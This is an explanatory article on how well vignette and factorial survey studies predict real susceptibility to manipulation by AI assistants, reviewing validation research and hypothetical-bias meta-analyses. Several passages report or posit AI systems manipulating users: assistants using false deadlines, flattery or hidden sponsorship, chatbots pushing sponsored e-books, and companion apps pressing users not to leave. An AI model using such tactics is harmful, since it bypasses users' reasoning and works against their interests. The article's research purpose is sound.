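# How well vignette studies predict real user susceptibility to AI manipulation

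## What is a vignette study, and what would it mean for one to predict manipulation?

In a vignette study, people read a description of a situation and report a judgment or say what they would do. Social scientists have run such studies since the 1970s, on subjects including hiring, family migration and the bribing of academic staff, and researchers now use them to study artificial intelligence. One concern about conversational AI assistants is that they might manipulate the people who consult them. Vignettes are an inexpensive and harmless way to ask people how they would react. Their answers may not match what they do when an assistant actually tries to manipulate them, and how closely they match depends a good deal on what the researcher hopes to predict.

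### A worked example

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant for help with a household budget, and it recommends a $240-a-year budgeting service when a free tool would do. Between 30 and 45 per cent of US consumers already use generative AI to research and compare products, according to estimates cited in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026).

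A researcher writes the exchange up as a short paragraph and varies three features. In some versions, the assistant falsely claims that the price doubles at midnight. In some, it tells the user that they are unusually good with money. In some, it states that the company selling the service pays for the recommendation. Every reader then says whether they would subscribe.

Three features, each present or absent, make eight versions (2 × 2 × 2), and a computer randomly picks which one each reader sees. The invented results below show the percentage of readers who say yes.

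| | Neither tactic | False urgency only | Flattery only | Both tactics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor not disclosed | 30 | 42 | 34 | 46 |
| Sponsor disclosed | 22 | 26 | 26 | 30 |

To find the effect of false urgency, the researcher subtracts the average for the four versions without it (28 percent) from the average for the four with it (36 percent), which gives 8 percentage points. Flattery and disclosure appear equally often in both groups, so their effects cancel out. Differences between readers, such as wealth, wariness and loneliness, also cancel out, apart from chance, because readers are randomly assigned to versions. The same calculation shows that flattery adds 4 points and disclosure subtracts 12. The effect of urgency also depends on disclosure. Urgency adds 12 points when the sponsor is hidden but only 4 when the assistant names it.

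Each of these figures is a treatment effect, the difference in an outcome between people exposed to something and comparable people who were not. A factorial survey is a vignette study that randomly varies several features of the situation to estimate the effect of each. *Designing Multi-Factorial Survey Experiments* (2020) points out that because a factorial survey is part of an ordinary survey, researchers can also use it to reach and compare very different kinds of respondents.

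The number of possible vignettes grows quickly as researchers add features. Kushnick (2013), in *Access to Resources Shapes Maternal Decision Making*, varied five features of a hypothetical mother and child, each with two levels, which made 32 vignettes. That was too many for one sitting, so each of the 40 women interviewed in rural Indonesia heard eight. Their answers still showed that a mother's ability to feed her children moved judgments of whether she would give up work to spend time with a child by almost a full point on a five-point scale. But using subsets meant that Kushnick could estimate the effects of single features and pairs, not larger combinations. Researchers may draw such subsets at random, which *Experimental Vignette Studies in Survey Research* identifies as the factorial survey tradition, or choose them according to a plan. Small choices of presentation can also matter.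 Auspurg and Jäckle, in *First equals most important?*, tested whether the order of the features changes their estimated effects.

Vignettes are practical for studying AI because researchers can easily change a paragraph of text. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) used them to vary six aspects of AI-assisted writing, on the grounds that building a working prototype for every combination would be impractical.

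### Manipulation, persuasion and susceptibility

Persuasion is any attempt to change beliefs or behaviour through communication. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or impairing a person's reasoning, for example through deception, pressure or exploited bias. This definition is workable, but philosophers have not agreed on one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) groups the main accounts into three families, which define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure that stops short of coercion. Each family has trouble with cases that suit another. One influential account equates manipulation with hidden influence, which fits a concealed sponsor well but fits nagging or a guilt trip poorly, since the target of a guilt trip usually knows what is going on.

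These disputes affect the budgeting vignette. The false deadline counts as manipulation on almost any view because it is both a lie and a source of pressure. Flattery is harder to classify, since a sincere compliment is harmless and a reader of a one-paragraph description may be unable to tell whether this one is sincere. Disclosure is the opposite of a manipulation tactic because it reveals something that would otherwise be hidden. A researcher who added up all three effects and called the total "manipulation" would be combining the effects of manipulation with those of other things.

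Susceptibility is how much a manipulative attempt changes a person's belief or behaviour compared with what would have happened without it. Counting the people who went along with the assistant does not measure this, because someone who would have bought a subscription anyway complied without being susceptible. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a test of tools that warn users about manipulative turns in a chat, reports a compliance rate, the proportion of steered decisions in which the participant chose what the AI favoured. This rate usefully separates resisting a tactic from recognising it, but on its own it does not show how many participants would have chosen the same option unprompted.

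In experiments by Salvi and colleagues, the size of the effect depended on the comparison. Participants picked an e-book from a catalogue in which the researchers had secretly marked one title in five as sponsored. When a chatbot had instructions to push the sponsored titles, 61.2 per cent of participants chose one, compared with 22.4 per cent using an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored titles first and 26.8 per cent using a chatbot that listed them first and described them neutrally. The effect is 38.8 percentage points against the search page and 34.4 against the neutral chatbot. The smaller figure is the better estimate of the effect of the sales talk itself.

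Researchers cannot directly observe an individual's susceptibility, because they would have to see the same person at the same moment both with and without a manipulative pitch. When they describe people as at risk, they nearly always mean groups in which the average effect is larger.

### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) distinguishes two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm lies in the influence itself, which undermines the person's ability to reason and decide. On this account, all manipulation involves process harm. Outcome harm occurs when the attempt succeeds and the changed belief or behaviour goes against the person's interest.

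Process harm and outcome harm can each occur without the other. If the user sees through the midnight deadline and closes the chat, the only harm is process harm. If the user pays and never opens the service, both occur. If the user pays in a panic and the service later saves them a thousand dollars, the way the assistant persuaded them was still wrong. An assistant that honestly recommends a poor product leaves the user worse off without manipulating anyone. The distinction also matters in law, because some legal rules apply only when the outcome is serious enough.

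A vignette can show which messages readers regard as manipulative, which bears on process harm, but it is much weaker evidence about outcomes. A question like "Would you subscribe?" concerns compliance, which is only a step toward being worse off. Even a real purchase doesn't establish that the buyer ended up worse off. Salvi and colleagues let participants swap their chosen book for one dollar, and those whom the chatbot had steered kept their books about as often as everyone else. After the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share keeping the book fell by roughly five points in the groups that had faced active persuasion. Most of the steered participants showed no sign of regretting a choice that the chatbot had plainly influenced. This is perhaps unsurprising for a harmless e-book, and the result might be different for a $240 subscription.

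### Five things a vignette might predict

A vignette study could predict how many people comply, whether a tactic raises or lowers compliance, how large the effect is, which tactic works best, or which individuals are most at risk. A study that predicts one of these well may predict the others poorly. In the following example, whose figures are again invented, researchers run a simpler version of the budgeting vignette and then make the same pitch for real to comparable people spending their own money.

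| Version | Say they would subscribe | Actually subscribe |
|---|---|---|
| No tactic | 40% | 10% |
| False urgency | 52% | 16% |
| Flattery | 46% | 22% |

The vignette predicts the number of people who comply very poorly. Without any tactic, four times as many people say they would subscribe as actually pay. It does correctly predict that both tactics raise subscriptions. Whether it overstates or understates the size of an effect depends on whether the effect is measured as a difference or a ratio. Urgency adds 12 percentage points in the vignette and 6 in reality, so the vignette doubles the effect. But urgency multiplies subscriptions by 1.3 in the vignette and 1.6 in reality, so by ratio the vignette understates it. Anyone who reports that vignettes exaggerate or shrink an effect should specify which measure they mean. The vignette also ranks the tactics in the wrong order, since urgency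 appears stronger to its readers but flattery produces more actual subscriptions.

The averages in the table cannot show who is at risk. Suppose half the participants are under 40, and urgency raises the stated figure by 18 points in that group but actual subscriptions by only 2. Among older participants, suppose the increases are 6 and 10 points. The averages would still be 12 and 6, as in the table, but warnings based on the vignette would target the younger group when the older group is more susceptible.

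A vignette study can also predict compliance rates closely but get the direction of an effect wrong. Suppose 11 per cent of readers say they would comply without flattery and 9 per cent with it, while the true figures are 10 and 14. Both predictions are within five points, but the study would conclude that flattery reduces compliance when it actually increases it.

*What Can We Learn From Factorial Surveys About Human Behavior?* (Petzold and Wolbring, 2019) compared what German students said they would do with what others actually did. Some students received an email about a scholarship that was obviously meant for someone else, and others saw a picture of the same email. In 66.5 per cent of responses to the picture, students said they would definitely alert the sender, but only 37.9 per cent of those who received the email did so. In both groups, a larger scholarship made people more helpful,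 and the intended recipient's name made no detectable difference. The vignette therefore predicted the direction of the effects but overestimated how often people would help. With 140 people in each group, the study was too small to tell whether the size of the effects differed between the groups.

The prediction that matters depends on who is using the evidence. An authority estimating how many customers a sales tactic has manipulated needs the size of the effect in percentage points and the number of people exposed. A developer choosing which of five tactics to train out of a model first needs only a ranking. Someone designing warnings for vulnerable users needs to know which users are vulnerable. This is the hardest of the three to predict because it requires reliable estimates of the effect within each group, not just on average.

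### The ladder of evidence

Between a described scenario and everyday life lie several intermediate kinds of study. It helps to think of them as rungs on a ladder.

In a described scenario, the format least like real use, the researcher controls every word and the reader risks nothing. The reader also sees the tactic in a few lines, with little else to attend to.

Live interaction is a more realistic design. Participants converse with a system, write their own messages and meet the tactic in the middle of other business, where they may miss it. They can also miss a disclosure that a careful reader of a vignette would notice. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment in which disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced its persuasiveness, 79.1 per cent of the participants who received the disclosure could correctly recall it afterwards. This realism takes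 away some of the researchers' control. A model that chooses its own words will use more flattery on some people than on others, perhaps because of something those people wrote, so researchers can no longer isolate each tactic's effect by comparing versions with and without it, as they can in a factorial survey. One remedy is to script the critical message, as De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) did in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. Their participants chatted freely for 15 minutes, said goodbye and then received one of six fixed replies, some of which pressed them to stay.

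In a study with real stakes, participants gain or lose something through their choice. The e-book experiments have real stakes, as do Google DeepMind's studies, in which participants could commit part of their bonus payment. Participants can no longer say yes without giving something up, but the stakes tend to be small. In every condition of the e-book study, more than 60 per cent of participants accepted one dollar in place of the book they had just selected. People who care that little about a choice may be easier to steer than people about to spend $240.

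A field experiment makes a randomised comparison in people's ordinary surroundings and measures their ordinary choices. The misdirected email study was one example. Participants have their own purposes and use their own money, they can ask a friend or wait a week, and they may not know they are being studied. They can also be exposed more than once, whereas the e-book study covered a single shopping session.

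Observed use, the top rung, consists of records of what people and deployed systems do without any intervention by researchers. Unlike the lower rungs, it can show how often the occasion for a tactic arises. De Freitas and colleagues found explicit farewells in 11.5 to 23.2 per cent of the conversations in three sets of chat records. They then audited six companion apps by sending 1,200 farewells. Five of the apps gave manipulative replies to an average of 37.4 per cent of the farewells they received, and the sixth, built for wellness, gave none. A language model wrote the farewells, so the audit documents how the apps behave but not how real customers respond. Observed use lacks random assignment, so users who stay after a manipulative reply may be the ones who were already reluctant to leave.

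Climbing the ladder therefore brings a study closer to the behaviour in question, but doesn't improve it in every respect. It also makes vignettes harder to check. Checking them requires a behavioural benchmark, a measure of real behaviour to compare with the vignette answers. Petzold and Wolbring argue that the two studies should have the same participants, setting and treatments, and differ only in whether they record intentions or actions. A vignette about a budgeting assistant and a field experiment with a real one would usually differ in all of these ways, and any of them could explain a gap between the results.

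## How closely have vignette answers matched real behaviour?

Studies that compare vignette answers with real behaviour are scarce, and they disagree. Möller and Petzold, in *When Do Factorial Survey Experiments Predict Real Behavior?*, reviewed 16 of them, on subjects including hiring, deviant behaviour and digital privacy. In some studies, vignette answers correctly indicated what drives behaviour, but in others they were wrong about both its causes and how common it is.

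None of the main studies concerns manipulation. Their respondents judged would-be citizens, job applicants or requests for data. But the studies do test whether people can read a description and report how they would act, and vignette studies of manipulative assistants depend on that ability too.

### Swiss citizenship votes

Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities decided immigrants' citizenship applications by referendum. Voters received a leaflet with a short description of each applicant, then accepted or rejected each one in a secret ballot. This was close to a vignette study with real consequences. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) used the votes as a behavioural benchmark in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*. Because they knew what information the leaflets contained, they could estimate how much each applicant characteristic affected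 the vote.

In 2014 the researchers surveyed 1,979 citizens, drawn at random from the same municipalities, about invented applicants. The applicants varied in sex, country of origin, age, years in Switzerland, education, command of German and degree of integration. The analysis included only respondents aged 30 or over who said they had voted in the old referendums.

Each respondent saw one of five formats, chosen at random. Two formats described the applicants in short paragraphs, as in an ordinary vignette. Two others presented the same facts in a table resembling a CV, which survey researchers call a conjoint design. Both the paragraph and table versions showed either one or two applicants per screen, and respondents could accept or reject each applicant. The fifth format showed two applicants in a table and required respondents to pick one. A separate sample of students and staff at a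 Zurich university later completed this forced-choice version.

In the real votes, country of origin had by far the largest effect. Voters were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to reject applicants from Turkey or the former Yugoslavia than otherwise similar applicants from the Netherlands. A high level of education lowered the chance of rejection by about 3 points, and sex, age and years in the country made almost no difference.

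The table below shows how far the survey estimates of 21 such effects were from the estimates based on real votes. For the last column, Hainmueller and colleagues predicted each real applicant's rejection rate twice, once from the survey and once from the votes, and correlated the two predictions.

| Format | Average error (points) | Largest error (points) | Effects significantly off, out of 21 | Correlation of predictions |
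|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table, two applicants | 2 | 9 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Table, two applicants, forced choice | 4 | 21 | 6 | 0.58 |
| Paragraph, two applicants | 3 | 15 | 4 | 0.49 |
| Table, one applicant | 5 | 19 | 7 | 0.49 |
| Paragraph, one applicant | 4 | 17 | 9 | 0.44 |
| Forced choice, university sample | 7 | 28 | 14 | 0.23 |

The table with two applicants matched the real votes most closely. It reproduced the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants almost exactly, even though the votes and the survey were more than ten years apart.

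The average errors make every format look more accurate than it was, because most of the 21 real effects were close to zero. A survey in which no characteristic mattered would have been nearly right about most of them. The format that described a single applicant in a paragraph had an average error of only 4 points, but none of its estimates for country of origin differed significantly from zero, so it missed the one large effect in the real votes. A researcher who relied on it could have concluded that these voters did not discriminate. Hainmueller and colleagues note that this format is probably the most widely used in the social sciences.

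Even the best format underestimated how many applicants voters would reject. It implied that they would reject about 21 per cent of the real applicants, but they had rejected 37 per cent.

### German employers

Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, tried to make a stricter comparison by studying the same employers twice. In 2022 they sent one fictitious application to each of 3,002 German firms that were advertising apprenticeships. Half the design varied ethnicity, using a German or Turkish name. The other half compared applicants who had only finished upper-secondary school with applicants who had also started college and dropped out.

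Eight weeks later, Forster and Neugebauer invited the same employers to take part in an online survey, without revealing that they had sent the earlier application. The 480 who completed it, 16 per cent of the total, each assessed eight invented applicants. Each applicant's short cover letter, CV and school diploma appeared together on one screen, far more detail than most vignettes provide. The employers rated every applicant and then chose which ones to invite to the next stage.

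| | Real applications | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Average invitation rate | 54% | 59% |
| Effect of a Turkish name | −7.0 points | −0.1 points |
| Effect of some college without a degree | +2.8 points (not significant) | −5.0 points |

Employers discriminated against Turkish names only in practice and marked down college dropouts only in the survey. Chance is unlikely to explain these differences. The standard errors imply that the true gap between the effect in the survey and the effect in practice is about 2.5 to 11.5 points for Turkish names and about 3 to 13 points for dropping out of college.

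The German survey came within five points of the overall rate but missed both effects, the opposite of the best format in Switzerland. The overall rates were close partly because the survey included some applicants with a lower school certificate, whom employers invited about 12 points less often. The field experiment had no such applicants.

*Invalidating Factorial Survey Experiments Using Invalid Comparisons Is Bad Practice* (Pickett, 2025) focuses on such differences. The fictitious applicants in the field experiment all had satisfactory grades, a middling social background and at least an upper-secondary certificate, while all three characteristics varied in the survey. This matters because the effect of a name is averaged over the applicants' other characteristics. If employers discriminate mostly between middling candidates, for instance, adding very strong and very weak ones will shrink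 the average. The two experiments would then have different estimands, the exact quantities they are meant to estimate, each defined by its population, exposure, comparison and outcome. By Pickett's count, only 310 of the 3,840 survey profiles matched the field applicants on all three characteristics, and employers saw 272 of those after profiles that did not match.

Pickett also objected that the names and photographs differed between the experiments, and that the real applications gave the applicant's reason for wanting to move, while the survey profiles did not. The employers in the survey knew that researchers were watching and could identify them. More than half had also recently invited a promising applicant who then turned them down or never replied, which might have changed how they judged the next applicants.

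In their reply, *Validating Factorial Survey Experiments*, Forster and Neugebauer (2025) argued that many of these differences are inherent in the methods. Identical profiles would have alerted the employers to the earlier experiment. Survey respondents always know they are in a survey. Fictitious applicants in the field compete with real ones whom researchers never see, so even identical profiles would have faced different competition. They also reran the survey analysis with controls for first names and photographs, and the effect of a Turkish name stayed at roughly zero.

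That last check used only the survey data, so it can't show whether there was something unusual about the two Turkish names used in the field, one for all the men and one for all the women. But the 7-point penalty agrees with earlier field research in Germany, so an odd choice of names probably didn't cause it.

*Too Soon to Dismiss?* (Schimke, Annen and Hochmuth, 2025) reanalysed Forster and Neugebauer's data and found that the original results did not hold in every robustness check and that the effects varied between occupational fields. This counts against Forster and Neugebauer's broadest conclusion, that factorial surveys are unsuitable for studying hiring. Forster and Neugebauer acknowledged that such surveys might do better with lower-stakes decisions, and they still recommend them for studying norms and attitudes.

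Pickett is right that the study cannot show that asking a hypothetical question caused the mismatch, but this is little reassurance for anyone hoping to predict behaviour from vignettes. Forster and Neugebauer matched the employers, the type of job and the application documents far more closely than most researchers do. If the remaining differences were enough to erase a 7-point effect, a one-paragraph vignette is unlikely to predict such an effect correctly except by luck.

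### People who say yes and then don't

According to Princeton University's *Employers not as open to hiring ex-cons as they claim*, an earlier vignette study of employers (Pager and Quillian, 2005) found that more than 60 per cent said they would hire someone recently convicted of a drug crime, but fewer than 20 per cent offered an interview when such a person applied. The study also found no detectable association between employers' answers and their own behaviour, and other researchers have often cited this as proof that surveys cannot measure real conduct.

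The evidence for the missing association is weaker than the evidence for the gap in rates. Brauer, Day and Hammond, in *Do Employers “Walk the Talk” After All?*, calculated that the study lacked the statistical power to detect even a strong link between what individual employers said and did, and their own analysis could not rule one out. The evidence for the gap also has problems. Pager and Quillian read the vignette aloud over the telephone, which makes details hard to remember, and asked about hiring, whereas their field test counted callbacks. But an interview is a smaller commitment than a job, so if employers had meant what they said, callbacks should have been at least as common as stated willingness to hire.

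Findley, Laney and colleagues (2017), in *External validity in parallel global field and survey experiments on anonymous incorporation*, also found that a field experiment and a survey led to different conclusions. They studied nearly 4,000 firms that set up companies for clients in more than 180 countries. Posing as customers, they asked the firms for an anonymous company, which international transparency standards discourage. They later put similar requests to the same firms in an openly declared survey. They give two likely reasons for the difference. Firms with something to hide may have declined the survey, and those that took part may have given answers that made them look respectable.

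Whiting and Ma (2020), in *Validating Vignette Designs with Real-world Data*, surveyed 1,897 rural residents of three Chinese provinces about disputes over land rights. They compared what people said they would do in a hypothetical dispute with what those who had been through a real one reported doing. The vignettes overstated legal action overall, and most of all expensive steps such as petitioning the government or going to court. The vignettes and the reports of real disputes also gave significantly different estimates of how political connections and legal knowledge affect the decision to act. The real behaviour was self-reported, and people who had been through a dispute may differ from those who only imagined one.

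The misdirected email experiment by Petzold and Wolbring avoided that last problem through random assignment, though spam filters may have caught some of the real emails and made the recipients look less helpful than they were. Their results also suggest that vignettes can understate an effect when answers are already near the top of the scale and have little room to rise. In the field, a scholarship worth €897 a month instead of €100 raised the share of students who alerted the sender by about 20 points. In the survey, where the average answer was already 8.9 on a scale from 0 to 10, it raised the stated likelihood of doing so by only about 0.3 points.

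The studies above all compare groups, but Kmetty and Stefkovics (2025), in *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment*, tested whether vignettes can predict what individuals will do. In 2022, Hungarian respondents rated from 0 to 10 how willing they would be to give researchers their social media data under various conditions. Nine months later, 769 of them received a real request. Sixty-two per cent consented, but only 21 per cent went on to download their data and upload it to the researchers' website.

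The correlation between stated willingness and actual donation was 0.28. Among people who had given the maximum score of 10, 34.7 per cent donated, compared with 7.7 per cent of those who had given 0, so the answers had some predictive value. Part of the gap between answers and behaviour has causes other than the use of vignettes. Petzold and Wolbring cite a meta-analysis in which intentions and behaviour had an overall correlation of only 0.47. About a quarter of the Hungarian sample also began the upload but never finished it, so some probably meant what they said and found the task too hard.

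The traits that predicted willingness were often different from those that predicted donation, so a researcher using the vignettes to find likely donors would have looked for the wrong people. This is more worrying for anyone trying to identify people vulnerable to manipulation. Fewer than 20 per cent of the least open-minded people, as measured by a personality questionnaire, were likely to give a high willingness score, compared with more than 65 per cent of the most open-minded, but this trait made no detectable difference to who donated. Education had no significant effect on willingness, but the predicted donation rate rose from under 10 per cent among the least educated to more than 30 per cent among graduates. Kmetty and Stefkovics did not test whether the features they varied in the vignettes, such as payment, had the same effects on real donations.

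### Why the results disagree

The evidence suggests that drawing respondents from the right population matters more than having the same people answer the survey and make the real decision. Forster and Neugebauer repeated their analysis with only the employers who had taken part in both experiments, and the survey results came no closer to real behaviour. In Switzerland, Hainmueller and colleagues got good results from respondents most of whom were not matched to their own votes. Their university sample did worse with an identical forced-choice format. It showed no penalty for Turkish or Yugoslav applicants, and it showed a penalty of 8 to 10 points for Austrians and Germans that was absent from the real votes.

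Comparing survey answers with the same people's later behaviour can make a survey look more accurate than it is, because stating an intention can strengthen it. According to the summary in *Surveys and Experiments*, Chandon, Morwitz and Reinartz (2005) found that the link between intention and behaviour was 58 per cent stronger among consumers who had answered a survey than among comparable consumers who had not. The Hungarian correlation of 0.28 might therefore be lower among people who had not been surveyed first. The German employers received the real application before the survey, so the survey cannot have affected their behaviour.

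Low effort is a better-supported explanation, at least for the Swiss results. A respondent in a hurry can accept every applicant without reading the descriptions, which pushes every effect towards zero. In the single-paragraph format, 72 per cent of respondents accepted everyone, compared with 56 per cent of those who saw two applicants in a table. Respondents were randomly assigned to a format, so the format must have caused the difference. Those who saw applicants in pairs also spent about 60 per cent longer on their decisions.

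This is probably only part of the explanation. If the formats had differed only in how many people accepted everyone, a 17-point penalty in the paired table would have shrunk to about 11 points in the single paragraph, but it seems to have shrunk more than that. Low effort also doesn't explain the German results. Forster and Neugebauer divided their respondents into three groups by how long they spent on each applicant, and again by how seriously they said they took surveys. Even the slowest and most serious groups showed no sign of the discrimination found in the field.

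Social desirability, the tendency to give answers that other people would approve of, may explain why the survey missed the discrimination, since rejecting someone for having a Turkish name is illegal in Germany and few recruiters would want to admit to it. It doesn't easily explain why the survey also got the effect of education wrong, because nobody need be embarrassed about preferring one level of education to another. The survey was also no more accurate among employers who scored low on a questionnaire measuring their need for approval. That is a fairly weak test, since six questions about, say, staying factual in arguments may not identify someone who would hide ethnic bias. The Swiss study is stronger evidence that the problem can be overcome. Switzerland's constitution also prohibits discrimination by origin, yet respondents who compared applicants in a table discriminated about as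 much as voters had in secret ballots.

The effort of acting explains why vignettes overstate behaviour better than it explains why they get effects wrong. Saying that one would go to court or upload years of personal data takes a second, whereas doing it takes days or hours. This is consistent with Whiting and Ma's finding that the gap widened for more demanding actions, but not with the results for German employers, whose invitation rates were still close even though interviews take time and money. Nor does effort easily explain why the Hungarian vignettes picked out the wrong people. Kmetty and Stefkovics describe an earlier study by Keusch and colleagues (2024), who asked for Facebook data at the end of the survey itself. About 80 per cent of those respondents said they were willing and only a third completed the donation, but broadly the same characteristics predicted both. The task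 was about as tedious as the Hungarian one, so the main difference may have been the nine-month delay in the Hungarian study.

Möller and Petzold consider both social norms and how demanding the behaviour is. They argue that vignettes tend to identify the causes of behaviour when acting is easy or few norms apply, even if they overstate how many people will act. When a strong norm favours one answer and following it is difficult, vignettes reliably show neither the causes nor how many people will act. A recruiter can easily treat all applicants equally in a survey, but doing so at work may mean interviewing people whom the firm does not want.

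This is the most plausible general account so far, and it fits most of the failures. But researchers assign the labels after seeing the results, and they do not always agree. Petzold and Wolbring placed the Swiss votes among situations that mostly involve few normative expectations, whereas Hainmueller and colleagues had chosen them as a hard test because they expected respondents to hide their prejudices. The account also does not explain the German education effect. A convincing test would classify situations in advance and then predict which vignettes will fail.

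Making a vignette look more realistic seems to help less than expected. The single-paragraph format most closely resembled the Swiss leaflets, yet it was less accurate than either paired format without a forced choice. Forster and Neugebauer used elaborate application documents, but their survey answers still matched real behaviour poorly, even among the 61 per cent of employers who said the profiles closely resembled their usual applicants. Matching the terms of the real decision may be more useful. Kmetty and Stefkovics predicted donations somewhat better from the vignettes with the highest payment, which was closest to the real offer, than from all the vignettes together.

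Showing options side by side doesn't guarantee a match with real behaviour either, since the German employers made their final choices from a page listing all eight applicants. The Swiss votes were easier to reproduce because the leaflet contained nearly everything the researchers needed. A firm's decision to invite someone also depends on who else has applied and how badly it needs to fill the post, and both are hard to include in a profile.

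### How manipulation differs from these cases

A conversation with an AI assistant is even harder to reproduce in a vignette. Paying $240 for a budgeting service is also a fairly large expense, and few people like to admit that flattery works on them. By Möller and Petzold's reasoning, these conditions make vignette answers a poor guide to real behaviour.

Getting respondents to pay more attention, as in the Swiss study, might not improve accuracy here. It made answers about citizenship more accurate because voters also had to weigh the facts about an applicant. A manipulative tactic may succeed because its target is not paying attention, so careful respondents could predict real behaviour less well than careless ones. Showing two versions of the assistant's pitch side by side, one with the false midnight deadline and one without, would also draw attention to the deadline, whereas the user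 of a real assistant sees only one version.

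## Do hypothetical choices misstate the effect of an influence attempt, or only the level of behaviour?

The comparisons with Swiss voters and German employers changed several things at once, so they cannot show how much of any mismatch came from asking about an imaginary choice. Economists have tried to isolate that difference. In a typical experiment, they show the same product to two similar groups, ask the first group what they would pay for it, and make the second group's offers binding.

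Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would choose or pay (their stated preference) and what they choose when the consequences are real (their revealed preference). It became a subject of its own because governments wanted to know how much the public values things that nobody sells, such as forests and endangered species, and had little evidence except surveys.

Researchers studying manipulation want to know whether a survey correctly shows how many more people would buy the $240 budgeting service after hearing about a false deadline. Most research on hypothetical bias measures errors in the level of behaviour, not in the effect of an influence attempt.

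### What people say they would pay

Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005) collected 83 comparisons from 28 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*. For each comparison, they divided the average amount people said they would pay by the average amount people actually paid. The ratios ranged from 0.76 to 25.08, with a median of 1.35. The mean was higher, at 2.60, because of a few very large overstatements.

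Later meta-analyses found a similar pattern. *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2020) covered 462 comparisons from 87 studies and found a mean ratio of stated to real values of 2.11 and a median of 1.41. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* (Kanya, Sanghera and colleagues, 2019) found an average ratio of 3.2, with a range from 0.7 to 11.8, but a pooled estimate of 1.79. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) found the lowest average overstatement, 21 per cent across 115 comparisons. It covered only consumer goods, averaged the ratios on a logarithmic scale, which gives extreme values less weight, and dropped two comparisons in which stated values were eight or nine times the real ones. In 16 of the 115 comparisons, people said they would pay less than they actually paid.

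A typical survey overstates what people will pay by roughly 20 to 40 per cent, but occasionally one overstates it by several hundred per cent. This variation is more of a problem than the average overstatement. Dividing every stated amount by 1.4 would be about right for the median study, but in one in ten of the private-good comparisons that Atozou and colleagues examined, the stated amount was more than 3.69 times what people actually paid.

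The meta-analyses are less useful for predicting which surveys will be badly wrong. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, drew on 131 studies and found more bias for public goods, such as environmental protection, than for private ones. Foster and Burrows (2017) found the opposite, according to Atozou and colleagues' comparison of earlier work.

Price is another example. Murphy and colleagues estimated that a stated value of $10 is close to what people really pay, while a stated value of $32.50 is about double what they pay. This would suggest that answers to a vignette about a $240 service are heavily inflated. But part of the pattern is automatic, because stated values are more likely to be high where people have exaggerated. Schmidt and Bijmolt used the real value and found a much weaker, only borderline significant relationship. Their estimate implies that an extra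 $240 of real value raises the ratio of stated to real value by about 5 per cent.

Schmidt and Bijmolt also compared ways of asking people what they would pay. Marketing textbooks advise against asking directly and recommend having people choose between products that differ in price and other features. The recommended method overstated real payments more than direct questions did, by about 10 per cent. In the Swiss study, a similar format, the table with two applicants, came closest to the real effects. The two findings are compatible because a format can accurately show what influences a choice while misstating how many people will make it.

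Researchers have several techniques for reducing hypothetical bias, including a script that warns respondents about it. *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments* (Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga) reports mixed evidence that the script works.

### Why a bias in levels does not reveal a bias in effects

In *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, Fitzgerald (2026) argues that research of this kind cannot show whether hypothetical choices distort treatment effects. Let Y be the outcome, such as whether a person subscribes. Let D be 1 for people who face the influence attempt and 0 for those who don't, and let S be 1 if the choice is hypothetical and 0 if it is real.

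The bias in the level is the hypothetical mean minus the real mean:

Level bias = E[Y | S = 1] − E[Y | S = 0]

The bias in the effect is the hypothetical effect minus the real effect. Writing Y(D, S) for the outcome under each combination, it is

Effect bias = (E[Y(1, 1)] − E[Y(0, 1)]) − (E[Y(1, 0)] − E[Y(0, 0)])

Both quantities appear in a standard model of an experiment that randomly assigns D and S:

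Y = α + β₁D + β₂S + β₃(D × S) + error

The influence attempt changes the outcome by β₁ when the choice is real and by β₁ + β₃ when it is hypothetical. The effect bias is therefore β₃, called an interaction because it measures how much the effect of one variable depends on another. The level bias is β₂ + pβ₃, where p is the share of participants who face the influence attempt, so β₃ can't be worked out from the level bias alone. Most experiments on hypothetical bias don't include an influence attempt, so they can't estimate β₃.

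Two invented cases show how much the bias in the level of behaviour can differ from the bias in the effect. In each, half the participants see the false deadline, and the figures are the percentages who subscribe or say they would.

| | No tactic | False urgency | Average | Effect of urgency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, hypothetical | 50 | 58 | 54 | 8 |
| Case 1, real | 10 | 18 | 14 | 8 |
| Case 2, hypothetical | 14 | 18 | 16 | 4 |
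| Case 2, real | 10 | 22 | 16 | 12 |

In case 1, β₂ is 40 and β₃ is 0, so the survey overstates subscriptions by 40 percentage points but measures the effect of urgency correctly. In case 2, β₂ is 4 and β₃ is −8, so the level bias is 4 + (0.5 × −8) = 0. A researcher who compared only the averages would conclude that hypothetical answers were as good as real ones, even though the survey understated the effect of urgency by two thirds.

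Fitzgerald looked at 46 articles that cite one or both of two studies in which people made similar choices about risk or about waiting for money whether or not the payments were real. Fifteen of the 46 articles cited those studies to justify using only hypothetical data.

The Swiss and German studies loosely resemble the two cases. The best Swiss format predicted the main effect correctly but not the level of behaviour, while the German survey predicted the level correctly but not the main effect.

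Fitzgerald's algebra is right, but a level bias still matters when the outcome is a percentage. Case 1 has no effect bias in percentage points, but urgency multiplies real subscriptions by 1.8 and hypothetical ones by only 1.16. A high level can also leave little room for an effect to show, as in the survey about misdirected emails. A large level bias makes it hard for the effect to be right in both percentage points and proportions, though it doesn't prove that the effect is wrong.

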